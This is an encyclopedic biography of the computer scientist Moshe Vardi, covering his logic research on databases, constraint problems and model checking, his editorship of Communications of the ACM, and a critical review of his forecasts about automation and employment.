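# Moshe Vardi: logician, editor and critic of computing's effects on society

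## Education, research posts and the editorship of Communications of the ACM

Moshe Ya'akov Vardi (born 1954) is an Israeli computer scientist and a professor at Rice University in Houston, Texas. He works on mathematical logic and its uses in computing, especially in databases and in checking that hardware and software work as intended. From 2008 to 2017 he edited Communications of the ACM, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing researchers and professionals. During those years he also became a public critic of computing's effects on jobs and society.

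Logicians do not usually find much of an audience for their views on computing's effects on society. Vardi has one partly because of his standing among computer scientists and partly because *Communications of the ACM* gave him a monthly page. TU Wien, in *Moshe Y. Vardi*, puts the citations of his work at over 50,000 and credits his lectures and articles on robots and artificial intelligence with a strong influence on public debate. The university gave him an honorary doctorate in 2018, so it is a sympathetic source. His standing rests on theorems he proved, but his forecasts about jobs must be checked against labour statistics, and his case for regulating technology companies is a moral and political argument that no proof can settle.

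### From physics to database theory

Vardi's high school taught no computer science, but in 1971 he saw a newspaper advertisement for a two-week programming course and asked his father for the fifty-dollar fee. He told *Imprints* (2018), the newsletter of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences at the National University of Singapore, that he enjoyed the course so much he almost gave up physics. He took a heavy physics major with a minor in computer science at Bar-Ilan University in Ramat Gan and graduated in 1974.

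The curriculum vitae in Academia Europaea's *Moshe Y. Vardi* lists his later degrees as an M.Sc. from the Weizmann Institute of Science in 1980 and a Ph.D. from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1981. The doctorate is easily misattributed to the Weizmann Institute. Catriel Beeri, of the Hebrew University, advised both theses, and Vardi was working in Jerusalem as a research assistant before he finished the Weizmann degree. The online biography from the Baker Institute, Rice's public policy institute, also lists no degree after the M.Sc.

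Both theses are about the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd set out in Communications of the ACM in 1970. A relational database keeps information in tables. One table might list employees and their departments, and another the departments and their buildings. A query such as "who works in building 4?" combines the two. Logic applies because each row represents a fact and a query amounts to a formula with gaps. The answer consists of the values that fill the gaps and make the formula true.

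Vardi's doctoral thesis was about data dependencies, the rules that every valid version of a database must obey. If each employee belongs to one department and each department occupies one building, then each employee works in one building, and the designer need not impose that as a separate rule. The thesis studied the "implication problem" of its title, which asks in general whether a given set of rules implies another rule.

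### Stanford, IBM and the turn to verification

Vardi went to Stanford University in September 1981 for a two-year postdoctoral post. He intended to return to an academic job in Israel but stayed in California for twelve years. After the postdoc, he spent a year as a visiting scientist at IBM's research laboratory in San Jose, then a year at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information. In 1985 he took a permanent research job at IBM's Almaden Research Center.

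Vardi came to his second subject, formal verification, more or less by accident. He shared a room at a conference to save money with Pierre Wolper, then a doctoral student, whose ideas drew him into the field. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a hardware or software design meets a stated requirement. Vardi described most of his research as opportunistic in this way in the Institute for Mathematical Sciences interview.

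Verification is needed because a computer follows its instructions exactly, even when they are wrong. An engineer can test a chip by running it on some inputs and checking the outputs. Testing can reveal a fault but can rarely rule one out, because even a modest design can behave in more ways than anyone has time to try. In formal verification, the engineer writes the requirement as a formula, describes the design just as precisely, and shows that every behaviour of the design satisfies the formula.

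The designer of a circuit that lets two processors share one memory might require that every request for the memory is eventually granted. No finite test can show that the circuit breaks this requirement, because a processor that has waited a million steps might still get its turn on the next one. With logic, the designer can state a requirement about an endless run and reason about all such runs together. In model checking, the branch that Vardi and Wolper worked on, a program does this automatically by examining every possible behaviour of a model of the system. The guarantee covers only the requirement as written, and applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

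Computer scientists argued for years about whether formal verification could work in practice. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis put the sceptics' case in Communications of the ACM in 1979. Vardi told Calude, in *Interview with Professor Moshe Y. Vardi*, that the debate had become "somewhat moot" because industry was using model checkers routinely. He conceded more to the sceptics on proof checking, which takes far more human labour and which companies reserved for critical hardware such as floating-point arithmetic.

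From 1997 onwards, Vardi spent several summers as visiting faculty at Intel's design centre in Haifa. Intel's engineers liked the logic but found it too academic. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Finding the Beauty in Computer Science and Engineering* (2025), Vardi and the company then designed an industrial language for stating requirements, which led to an IEEE standard.

At Almaden he also began writing *Reasoning About Knowledge* with Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses. The book uses logic to analyse what several agents know, including what they know about one another's knowledge. It took ten years and appeared in 1995. When Halpern proposed it, there was not enough material to fill a book, so the four had to do much of the research as they went along. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers all cite it.

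From December 1989 Vardi managed four research groups at Almaden, covering discrete mathematics, the foundations of computer science, functional programming languages and system fundamentals. When IBM's business later declined, he concluded that an industrial laboratory spends money rather than making it, so its researchers should know who funds them and what the funder gets in return. When he decided to leave, he had offers from Rice and Bell Labs. Bell Labs was much more prestigious, but he had, as he put it, a bad feeling about the industry, and he chose the small university. By his account, Bell Labs collapsed about six years later.

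### Rice University

Vardi joined Rice in December 1993 and chaired its computer science department from the following month until June 2002. IBM had sent him to management school, which he thought gave him an advantage over colleagues who had never left academia. In January 2001 he also became director of the university's Computer and Information Technology Institute, which was renamed the Ken Kennedy Institute for Information Technology in 2008, after the late Rice computer scientist. He was still its director in January 2019.

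The institute brought together people from different departments whose work touched on information technology. Before it changed its name, Vardi told Calude that the "Information Revolution" was transforming society and that Rice saw this as an opportunity, not a threat. Unlike his later views, this description did not mention social costs. He was already interested in ethics, but more narrowly. He had organised a seminar on research ethics, which covered topics such as the use of public funds and who should count as an author on a paper. Students loved it, but too few of the faculty were interested for it to become a regular course.

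### How a logician came to edit the magazine

Vardi's editorship grew out of a worry about programmers' jobs. After the dot-com crash, many people in computing feared that companies would move the work abroad and that students would stop studying the subject. Vardi was then on the board of the Computing Research Association (CRA), where he met John White, the ACM's chief executive. In *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, he recalled telling White that the profession needed to understand what was going on. White asked him to help lead a study of offshoring, which the ACM published in 2006. White then asked him to take on the magazine, in what Vardi called an "ambush", with the computer scientists David Patterson and Maria Klawe there to help.

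In the 1970s the magazine published some of the field's founding papers, including the one that introduced RSA encryption. By the 1990s it focused so heavily on management information systems, the study of how organisations use computers, that many ACM members had stopped caring about it. Cantrill (2009), in *Queue, CACM, and the rebirth of the ACM*, recalled a president who admitted that he could not bear to read the magazine even while his name was on the masthead. Patterson, as ACM president, began the effort to revive it in early 2005. Vardi took on the task in January 2007, the ACM's council approved a new editorial model that June, and the new version appeared in July 2008.

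Vardi believed the magazine had become narrow without anyone deciding that it should. In *Ten Years at the Helm of Communications of the ACM*, he compared it to a neighbourhood that changes character as individual residents move in and out. A scholarly journal normally works by what he called filtration, in which authors send in articles and editors choose among them. But authors decide where to send an article by looking at what a journal has already printed. Once the magazine had published many articles on management systems, it received more of them, and authors in other fields took their work elsewhere. Stricter reviewing could not have fixed this, because reviewers only see what is submitted.

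The remedy was curation, with editors deciding what readers ought to hear about and finding people to write it. This required many editors, and by the end of Vardi's term the board had about 100 volunteers. The Contributed Articles section received 202 submissions in 2016, most of them unsolicited. Invited submissions went through the same peer review as the rest, although Vardi acknowledged that they stood a better chance of acceptance.

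In 2008 Communications of the ACM introduced Research Highlights, a section for outstanding papers from computing conferences. Board members and approved outside organisations nominated papers, and the board picked among them. The authors then rewrote their papers for a broad readership, as Vardi explained in the magazine's July 2008 issue, and an expert in the field wrote a one-page introduction on why the work mattered. The magazine also took over a Practice section for working programmers from ACM Queue, the association's publication for practitioners, and carried much more news.

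Vardi also used the magazine to address computing's effects on society. In autumn 2008, his *Let Us – Together – Make CACM Exciting* listed societal impact among the subjects he wanted contributed articles to cover, alongside research results and education. The Viewpoints section, which he kept from the old magazine, published opinion pieces on largely nontechnical questions and debates between opposing authors. He was also willing to criticize his own readers in his editor's letters. One early letter likened computing researchers to a driver who hears that a car is on the wrong side of the road and wonders why there are so many.

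The relaunch was praised warmly, but mostly by people who had a part in it. Cantrill had been involved with Queue and was delighted to see its articles reach academics. Alfred Aho and Georg Gottlob, who wrote from what they called a front-row seat, said in Communications of the ACM in 2014 that the magazine now followed the model of *Science*, but they thought it too early to say whether it would earn the same prestige. The ACM gave Vardi its Presidential Award in 2017. In its announcement, which the CRA reprinted, it put the magazine's worldwide circulation at nearly 100,000 and credited him with the website, the digital edition and the mobile apps.

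The circulation figure reflects the size of the ACM more than how many people read the magazine, because the society published it for its members and already had 90,000 of them in 2008. A better sign that Vardi's changes succeeded is that the next editor, Chien, kept the magazine's structure. Vardi stepped down on 30 June 2017, and *Today's Communications of the ACM*, which Chien wrote at the start of his term, describes essentially the same sections and calls them the product of a "radical editorial transformation". Vardi stayed on as a senior editor and has continued to write for the magazine, including columns on the ethics of computing.

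### Later posts at Rice

Rice made Vardi a University Professor, its highest academic title, from 1 January 2019. He was the eighth person to hold it, according to *Computer scientist Vardi named University Professor* in Rice News. The title allows its holder to teach in any department, which suited his next project, the Initiative on Technology, Culture and Society. The provost announced at Vardi's inaugural lecture on 22 January that Vardi would lead the initiative, with an advisory board that included members from chemistry, philosophy and English.

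The plan combined research on the social effects of technology with teaching, public events and work with the Baker Institute on policies to deal with the harms. Vardi's tone had changed a good deal since the days of the "Information Revolution". He said in Rice News' *Vardi leading new initiative on technology, culture and society* that he had always thought of himself as making the world better by adding to knowledge, and that it was a "shock" to realise that people could also use the knowledge for harm.

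Ethics teaching had earlier failed to become established, but in 2018 Vardi began a course on ethics and accountability in computer science. *Moshe Vardi stands up and shouts* (Phelan, 2024) reported that the department voted in spring 2023 to require it of undergraduates. Instead of taking a final exam, students write an essay on their own social responsibilities. Besides the University Professorship, Vardi holds the Karen Ostrum George Distinguished Service Professorship in Computational Engineering. The Baker Institute lists him as a Rice Faculty Scholar and as leader of the initiative.

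### Honours

Most of Vardi's prizes are for research. He and Wolper shared the Gödel Prize in theoretical computer science in 2000 for their work on verification. In 2006 they received the ACM's Paris Kanellakis Award, which is for theory that has made a difference in practice, with Gerard Holzmann and Robert Kurshan. Database researchers gave Vardi their Edgar F. Codd Innovations Award in 2008.

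Vardi's later awards recognized his career as a whole. In May 2021, according to Academia Europaea, he received the Knuth Prize, for contributions to the foundations of computer science, and the Allen Newell Award, for work that ranges widely within computing or connects it to other disciplines. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 2025 for developing logic as a common framework for computing. He is also a member of the US National Academy of Engineering (2002) and National Academy of Sciences (2015), and a foreign member of the Royal Society (2023).

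A smaller number of Vardi's awards are for service to the profession. The Computing Research Association honoured him in 2010, and he was the first person to receive the ACM's Presidential Award twice, in 2008 and 2017.

Vardi's only major prize concerning his views on technology and society is the Norbert Wiener Award for Social and Professional Responsibility, which the IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology gave him in July 2021. The society commended his "leadership in raising awareness" of the harm that computing and communication technologies can do, according to the citation quoted in Rice News (*Vardi wins award for social and professional responsibility*). This was not a judgment on whether his forecasts about jobs had come true.

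## Mathematical results on databases, verification and constraint problems

Most of Vardi's prizes are for theorems. The best known of these concern how much work a computer must do to check a question, written as a logical formula, against something such as a database, a map or a circuit design, and how quickly that work grows.

### The cost of a database query

Theorists usually measure how hard a problem is by how the running time grows with the length of the input. If the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. This is the usual rough test of whether a computer can handle large cases. The input to a database search consists of the data and a much smaller query. In *Database Queries*, a lecture from 2012, Vardi put the size of a typical input at 10^9 + 100, a billion for the data and a hundred for the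 query. Doubling the query affects the running time more than doubling the data does, even though it adds far less to the total length.

An oddity in earlier results led Vardi to this. A more powerful query language seemed to be easier to evaluate than a weaker one. Ashok Chandra and David Harel had found in 1979 that evaluating first-order queries, which are built from "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Fixpoint queries took only polynomial time, even though they can express everything that first-order queries can and more, such as whether any sequence of flights, however long, connects two cities.

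Vardi's 1982 paper, *The Complexity of Relational Query Languages*, measured separately how the data and the query affect the computing resources needed to answer a query. Data complexity describes how those resources grow with the data when the query is fixed. Expression complexity, also known as query complexity, describes how they grow with the query when the data are fixed. In practice, a trader looking for price discrepancies runs one query repeatedly on constantly changing prices, while census analysts run many different queries on figures that stay the same for ten years.

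Suppose a company wants to know whether it has a chain of command four people long, in which w manages x, x manages y and y manages z. The simplest program tries every combination of employees as w, x, y and z. With n employees it tries n^4 combinations, and with k variables it tries about n^k. At 1,000 employees there are a trillion combinations. Doubling the workforce multiplies this by 16, but adding a fifth person to the chain multiplies it by 1,000. A database course at the University of Washington (2013) introduced Vardi's distinction with the same kind of count.

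For any one query, k is fixed, so n^k is polynomial. If the query can grow as well, so can k, and the time becomes exponential. The program needs much less memory than time because it only stores its current choice for each variable, which takes about k × log n bits. First-order queries therefore need only logarithmic memory as the data grow, but they are PSPACE-complete when the query is part of the input. Fixpoint queries take polynomial time in the data and exponential time in the query. The oddity arose because the 1979 figure for first-order queries was for a growing query, while the one for fixpoint queries was for a fixed query.

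A fixed exponent can still be large. Mihalis Yannakakis pointed out in 1995 that n^k is much worse than a running time in which the exponent of n stays the same for every query. Two years later he and Christos Papadimitriou gave evidence that no program can achieve such a running time for conjunctive queries, the most common kind, which use only "and" and "there exists". Vardi's answer, also from 1995, was to measure a query by its number of variables instead of its length, because many long queries need very few variables. In the chain of command, once the program has listed everyone who has a manager, it can discard the managers' identities and reuse the variable. Two variables are enough for a chain of any length, and the time falls from about n^4 to about n^2 for each link. Finding the smallest number of variables is itself hard, but in 2004 McMahan and Vardi tried rules of thumb for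 keeping the number low and got an exponential improvement on large queries.

### The Feder–Vardi conjecture

In many familiar problems, the data stay fixed while the query grows. One example is colouring a map so that neighbouring countries never share a colour. The data are a small table of the colour pairs allowed at a border. With three colours, the table has six rows, such as red–green and green–red. The query has one variable for each country and requires the colours on either side of every border to appear as a row of the table. A bigger map needs a longer query, but the table stays the same. Theorists call this a constraint satisfaction problem and the fixed table its template.

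The problem is easy with two colours. If one country is red, its neighbours must be blue, their neighbours must be red, and so on, until either the whole map is coloured or two neighbours clash, in which case no solution exists. With three colours, a red country's neighbour could be blue or green, so a program has to choose and may need to undo the choice much later.

Three-colouring is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time methods for all of them.

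In 1993 Tomás Feder and Vardi conjectured that every constraint satisfaction problem with a fixed finite template is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. This was bold, because Richard Ladner had proved in 1975 that, unless every problem in NP is solvable in polynomial time, some fall into neither category. The evidence for the conjecture was also fairly narrow. According to *Favorite Theorems* (2024), Thomas Schaefer had proved such a result in 1978 for templates with two values, and Pavol Hell and Jaroslav Nešetřil in 1990 for undirected graphs.

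Feder and Vardi tried to find out what the known fast algorithms had in common. Some worked by propagation, as when the colour of one region on a two-colour map determines the colours of its neighbours. Others worked by Gaussian elimination, which solves linear equations by removing one unknown at a time. They built their account on group theory, which proved too narrow, as SIGLOG's *Winners of the 2018 Alonzo Church Award* (2018) explains. Other researchers replaced it with the polymorphism, an operation that combines several solutions to a problem into another solution. The original paper had suggested this idea only informally.

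For two-colouring, majority vote is a polymorphism. Given three correct colourings of the same map, it gives each country the colour it has in at least two of them. Neighbours have opposite colours in all three, so they also have opposite colours in the result. With three colours, a country might be red in one colouring, green in the next and blue in the last, which leaves no majority. If a tie-breaking rule makes it red, it could clash with a neighbour that is green, red and red in the same three colourings, and so red by majority. Breaking the tie in favour of green or blue fails in the same way.

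The general test is a little looser than majority vote. It requires a weak near-unanimity operation, which gives the same result wherever a single differing value appears among otherwise identical inputs. With three inputs, this means w(y,x,x) = w(x,y,x) = w(x,x,y). Zhuk (2017), in *A Proof of CSP Dichotomy Conjecture*, set out to prove a sharper form of the conjecture, in which a problem is solvable in polynomial time if its template has such an operation and NP-complete if it does not. Earlier researchers had proved that the problems without one are NP-complete, but they lacked a polynomial-time algorithm for all the rest.

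Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently found such an algorithm in 2017. Zhuk's algorithm repeatedly shortens the list of values that each variable may take, without ever removing the last solution, until it can treat what remains as linear equations in modular arithmetic. It therefore uses both propagation and elimination. Bulatov (2017), in *A dichotomy theorem for nonuniform CSPs*, had to go well beyond earlier proofs, which covered templates with up to seven values and some special families. He noted that deciding which side of the dichotomy a given template falls on is not trivial either.

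Proofs this long are easy to get wrong. Feder had announced one with Kinne and Rafiey, but experts doubted it and the three retracted it. A colleague's comments filled many gaps in Zhuk's first version, and Bulatov also patched a gap in his. Both corrected proofs still stand, and *A simplified proof of the CSP Dichotomy Conjecture and XY-symmetric operations* (2024) gives an easier argument that Zhuk's algorithm is correct. Feder and Vardi received the Alonzo Church Award in 2018. The citation, EATCS's *The 2018 Alonzo Church Award*, credits their conjecture with starting the research programme that led to the two proofs.

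### Knowledge and time

Vardi has also worked on systems that change over time, such as computers that exchange messages. *Reasoning About Knowledge*, his 1995 book with Fagin, Halpern and Moses, defines precisely what each part of such a system, called an agent, knows. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with what the agent has observed. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In one example, two generals will win only if they attack together, but their messengers may not get through. One proposes dawn and the other confirms, but the second general cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived, so the first must confirm the confirmation, and so on. However many messages arrive, the plan never becomes common knowledge, and the generals can never guarantee a joint attack. The same problem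 arises when two computers must either both record a payment or both cancel it.

Formal verification checks whether a system behaves correctly over time. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed that engineers write requirements in linear temporal logic, where "G p" means that p is true now and always, and "F p" means that p is true now or at some later time. The rule that every request is eventually granted becomes G(request → F grant). According to *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2021), experts at first had to write the proofs by hand. Model checking later automated this work.

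The early model-checking algorithms were complicated. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, found a simpler one that converts both the system and the requirement into Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads an endless sequence. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, pictures a green light that comes on whenever the machine is in an accepting state. The machine accepts the sequence if the light can come on infinitely many times. For any formula of linear temporal logic, a program can construct an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula.

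### A worked example

An example is a device that goes from idle to waiting to served and back to idle, and that may also stay in waiting. A request is active while the device is waiting, and the grant comes when the device is served. The requirement is G(request → F grant).

The model checker first negates the requirement. The device breaks the rule if at some point there is a request and no grant ever follows, written F(request ∧ G ¬grant). A Büchi automaton with two states accepts exactly these cases. It starts in state 0, which is not accepting, and can stay there whatever happens. At any step with a request and no grant, it may instead move to state 1, which is accepting and where it can stay only while there is no grant.

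Next, the model checker forms the product of the device and the automaton, which means it runs them side by side. At each step the automaton reads the device's current state, and then both move. The pair (waiting, 1), for example, means that the device is waiting and the automaton is in state 1. The table lists every pair reachable from the starting pair, (idle, 0).

| Pair | Next pairs if the device may stay in waiting | Next pairs if it may not |
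|---|---|---|
| (idle, 0) | (waiting, 0) | (waiting, 0) |
| (waiting, 0) | (waiting, 0), (waiting, 1), (served, 0), (served, 1) | (served, 0), (served, 1) |
| (served, 0) | (idle, 0) | (idle, 0) |
| (waiting, 1) | (waiting, 1), (served, 1) | out of reach |
| (served, 1) | none | none |

The device can break the rule if the table contains a loop that is reachable from the start and passes through state 1. The table has such a loop, because (waiting, 1) leads back to itself. The path to this loop gives the engineer a counterexample, in which the device goes from idle to waiting and never leaves.

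If the device can no longer stay in waiting, the only reachable pair with state 1 is (served, 1). Nothing leads out of that pair, because the automaton cannot continue past a grant. There is therefore no accepting loop, and the requirement holds. The model checker can establish this for endless behaviour by examining four pairs.

Negating the formula before building the automaton saves a great deal of work. Building an automaton for the requirement first and then converting it into one that accepts everything else can make the automaton's size doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

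The method takes time O(|M|·2^|φ|), where |M| is the size of the system and |φ| is the length of the requirement. Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues (2013), in *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing*, consider the exponential factor reasonable here, as does Vardi, because requirements are usually short. The requirement above has five symbols, so 2^|φ| is 32, and doubling the size of the system doubles the time. The greater difficulty is the size of the system, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A circuit with 30 on–off switches can have over a billion states.

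### Use in industry

One way to cope with so many states is to construct the pairs only as the search reaches them. Vardi, Wolper and two colleagues published an algorithm that does this in 1995, and according to Gaudel and colleagues, the model checker SPIN adopted it. Gerard Holzmann developed SPIN at Bell Labs. Its users can write a requirement in temporal logic or describe forbidden behaviour with a Büchi automaton, called a "never claim" in SPIN's language.

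The Dr. Dobb's article *Reliable design of concurrent software* introduces SPIN with an algorithm that H. Hyman published in Communications of the ACM in 1966. Hyman offered it as a simplification of a working algorithm for stopping two processes from using the same resource at once. His version can let both use the resource at the same time, but only if their steps interleave in an unlucky order, which is easy for a human reader to miss.

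Vardi and Wolper's Gödel Prize was for the automata-theoretic method, and their Kanellakis Award with Holzmann and Kurshan was for its use in practice.

Hardware companies needed a richer language than linear temporal logic, in which some useful requirements are awkward to write and others are impossible. For example, no formula can require a signal to be on at every second tick of the clock and leave it free in between. In July 2001 Vardi, who had by then spent several summers at Intel, spoke at a company symposium on how to design a language for such properties. Later industrial languages, including the IEEE standard Property Specification Language, add regular expressions, a pattern notation that most programmers already know. Researchers are still extending Vardi's constructions. In *Symbolic Automata*, Veanes, Ball and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) adapted one to systems whose variables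 can take infinitely many values, such as whole numbers.

### The limits of formal proof

In the worked example, deleting one transition from the model made the requirement true. In a real device, the same change might require a new timer or a different circuit for sharing access. If the engineers get that wrong, the device can still wait forever, even though the proof about the model is correct. Engineers can test the real device, but a finite set of tests can establish that it matches the model only under further assumptions, such as a limit on its number of internal states.

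The requirement can also be wrong. A device that takes a year to respond satisfies G(request → F grant), and so does one that never receives a request. One grant can satisfy ten requests. Vardi's survey gives a stricter version, G(request → (request U grant)), in which the request must stay active until the grant arrives. Either version might be translated into English as "every request is eventually granted", but a device that drops a request and grants it later satisfies only the looser one.

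Algorithms can detect some mistakes in requirements. They can find a requirement that no behaviour would satisfy, which is almost certainly an error, or one that no program could guarantee, such as a demand that a signal under outside control stay on for ever. But if a processor needs its turn within a microsecond and the engineer has asked only that it get a turn eventually, a design that is too slow will still pass the model checker.

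## Forecasts about automation and jobs, compared with the data

### Offshoring

Vardi's first study of employment was about his own profession. In 2003 and 2004, consulting firms predicted that millions of software jobs would move abroad, mainly to India. The ACM set up a task force, chaired by Vardi and Frank Mayadas, to examine the facts. According to Communications of the ACM, it had 30 volunteers from eight countries, including computer scientists and social scientists. They reviewed existing reports and data and heard from experts in person.

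In February 2006 Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi published the results as *Globalization and Offshoring of Software*. The United States was losing about 2 to 3% of its IT jobs to offshoring each year, far fewer jobs than its whole economy loses and creates in an ordinary year. It had more IT jobs than at the height of the dot-com boom. Some reports put 12 to 14 million American jobs at risk over the next 15 years, which the task force treated as an upper limit at best. The task force also warned that almost all such estimates came from consulting firms and needed scrutiny.

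The task force accepted the usual economic argument that countries gain from trade by specialising in what they do comparatively well, but it added that individual workers and towns could still lose. Four years later, in *Globalization and Offshoring of Software Revisited*, Vardi found no evidence that offshoring had measurably reduced total IT employment in developed countries, although call centres had moved. People kept asking him for a "one-bit answer" on whether offshoring was good or bad, and he would ask whom they meant it was good or bad for.

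Vardi recalled in the podcast *Moshe Vardi (Part 1) on social implications of technology* that the report, which led to his editorship of the magazine, attracted far more press attention than his technical work ever had. He learned from this how much people cared about jobs.

### What Vardi predicted

In the same podcast, Vardi traced his concern about AI to 2011, when IBM's Watson program beat two champions at *Jeopardy!*, the television quiz. He wrote about the prospects for AI in his editor's letter of January 2012. A reader, Robert Schaefer, objected in *From Syntax to Semantics for AI* (2012) that programs only follow rules, and asked who would decide which problems were worth solving.

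That October *The Atlantic* published Vardi's "The Consequences of Machine Intelligence". He told ASME, in *A World Without Work*, that the magazine had wanted an article on the computing pioneer Alan Turing, but the editor preferred the ending, which was about jobs. The article had 50,000 hits in three months, whereas his research papers had taken about 37 years to collect 37,000 citations.

Vardi did not expect machines to match people in the very near future, but he predicted that by 2045 they would be able to do "a very significant fraction" of human work, if not all of it (quoted in IEEE Spectrum, 2013). He based this on AI's progress over the previous 50 years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had picked the same year for the "singularity", when machines overtake human intelligence. Vardi wrote that Kurzweil's followers were not quite in the mainstream, in opening paragraphs reprinted in Nextgov's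 *The consequences of machine intelligence* (2012).

He was more cautious about the short term. In a February 2015 column in Communications of the ACM, he called it unlikely that machines would displace much human labour within about ten years, but thought it risky to bet against that happening within 50.

The forecast that made headlines came from Vardi's talk on 14 February 2016 at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Rice's press release, *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016), reported that he expected machines to be capable of almost any human job within 30 years. He raised mass unemployment only as a question: "Can the global economy adapt to greater than 50 percent unemployment?" He was predicting what machines would be able to do, and mass unemployment was a consequence he wanted people to prepare for.

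The news reports left out much of this. Zillman (2016), in *Scientists Warn that Robots and Artificial Intelligence Could Eliminate Work*, described an "especially dire warning" of mass unemployment. According to GeekWire, Vardi said that half the world's population might not have a job within 30 years. Newsweek Pakistan included his qualification that some human work would always be needed.

The 50% is also easy to misread. Vardi seems to have meant that half of adults would not be working, which is a much lower threshold than an official unemployment rate of 50%. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it falls when they stop looking. Vardi considered it misleading for this reason and preferred the participation rate, the share of people who either have a job or are looking for one. In a talk at Oxford two months earlier, Vardi (2015) had put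 participation among Americans aged 25 and over at about 75%, down from over 80% in 1980, and asked what would happen when it reached 50%.

### The argument and its evidence

Earlier machines took over particular skills, and workers moved to tasks the machines could not do. AI researchers are trying to build machines that can outdo people at everything, which would leave no tasks for workers to move to. The main obstacle is what the economist David Autor of MIT calls Polanyi's paradox. People know how to do many things they cannot explain, so no programmer can write down the rules. But Autor and Vardi both pointed out that a machine might learn the rules from examples instead.

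Vardi's favourite example was driving. In *The Future of Work*, he wrote that economists had argued in 2004 that driving was unlikely to be automated soon, and that a year later a Stanford car drove itself more than 100 miles along a desert trail. He predicted that within 30 years it would be "quaint, perhaps even illegal" for people to drive on public roads.

In this argument, workers on middling wages tend to lose work first, because they often do the routine office and factory tasks that computers are good at. Professional work was too difficult for computers, and much low-paid work was both difficult and hardly worth the expense of automating. In a June 2016 talk reported by Communications of the ACM, Vardi gave the example of a busboy, who clears tables in a restaurant. A robot would need dexterity and a good sense of its surroundings to do the job, and it would replace someone on the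 minimum wage. High-paid and low-paid jobs therefore grow while the share of middle-paid jobs shrinks, which economists call labour polarization.

The decline of middle-income jobs is the best-supported part of the argument, and Vardi took it largely from Autor. Jobs in sales, office work and similar fields used to make up most American employment, but their share had shrunk over 20 years. Autor found the same pattern in 16 European Union countries. Between 1979 and 2007, wages rose consistently for professionals, technicians and managers but stagnated for workers in the middle. Vardi thought workers who lost middle-paid jobs were more likely to settle for worse ones than to train for better ones. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi*, compared factory jobs at $25 an hour plus benefits with the $12-an-hour service jobs that many displaced workers ended up taking.

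Polarization does not mean that the total number of jobs will fall, because both ends are growing. To argue that the total would fall, Vardi also needed to show that the economy was not replacing the jobs it lost. He said that American factories were producing more than ever with about as many workers as in 1947. In *Humans, machines, and the future of work* (2016), he cited a finding that only 0.5% of the US labour force in 2010 worked in industries that had not existed in 2000. He also pointed to how few people technology companies employ. Detroit's three largest companies had 1.2 million workers in 1990, while Silicon Valley's three largest, worth over 20 times as much, had 190,000 in 2016.

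These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 0.5% excludes a laid-off machinist who finds work in a hospital, because hospitals are not a new industry. The manufacturing figures show that factories need fewer workers, but not that laid-off workers have failed to find jobs elsewhere.

Vardi also relied on a 2014 poll in which 43% of leading economists agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages. The question was about wages, not the number of jobs. In a talk at Oxford, he added the 30% who were uncertain and concluded that over 70% thought the explanation quite possible. Counting the uncertain with those who disagreed would, by the same method, show that 59% doubted it. He also cited a forecast by Gartner, a consulting firm, that smart machines could take over millions of middle-class jobs. In 2006, his own task force had warned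 readers about forecasts of this kind.

In *Will robots take our jobs?* (2016), he was more careful about causes, acknowledging that globalization, deregulation and the decline of unions might also explain what had happened to American workers. He compared the 43% there only with the 28% who disagreed.

Vardi did not think the problem would be solved even if machines could provide for everyone. He estimated that societies took at least 200 years to adapt fully to the industrial revolution, and that this time they might have 30. He discussed a basic income, in which the government would pay everyone, even millionaires, perhaps $20,000 a year. But he believed that people also need work to give their lives meaning, and he found a life of pure leisure unappealing. He liked to retell *Solon in Lydia*, a play by Theodor Herzl in which a young man invents a way to make flour without growing wheat.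 The men of Lydia no longer have to work, and they become quarrelsome and rebel.

### The economists' reply

Autor's main objection was that machines also make workers more valuable. Software that does an architect's calculations leaves more time for design, and if cheaper plans lead more people to build, firms may need more architects. Looking only at the tasks a machine takes over misses this extra demand. Autor accepted that routine workers were losing ground, but he expected the economy to adjust in the long run. He called predictions of the end of work "arrogant" and said in a lecture, quoted in Reason's *Are Robots Going to Steal Our Jobs* (2017), that people had been making them for 200 years.

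Economists also disagreed about how many jobs machines could take over. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated in 2013 that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation within perhaps a decade or two. A 2016 study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) put the figure at 9%. About 150 million Americans were in work at the time, so the two estimates amounted to roughly 70 million jobs and 14 million jobs.

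The gap came mostly from what the researchers counted. Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a single risk, so if software could do bookkeeping, they counted every bookkeeper as at risk. The OECD study looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing. Software can do only part of the job of a bookkeeper who also advises clients and chases late payments. The OECD figure is not a forecast of job losses either. If software does half of each bookkeeper's tasks, a firm may keep all its bookkeepers and give them other work, or keep half of them.

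In an article on Vardi, Kumar used Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate and inferred that technology would have to create roughly 100 million jobs. Even if their estimate is right, that figure is about 30 million too high.

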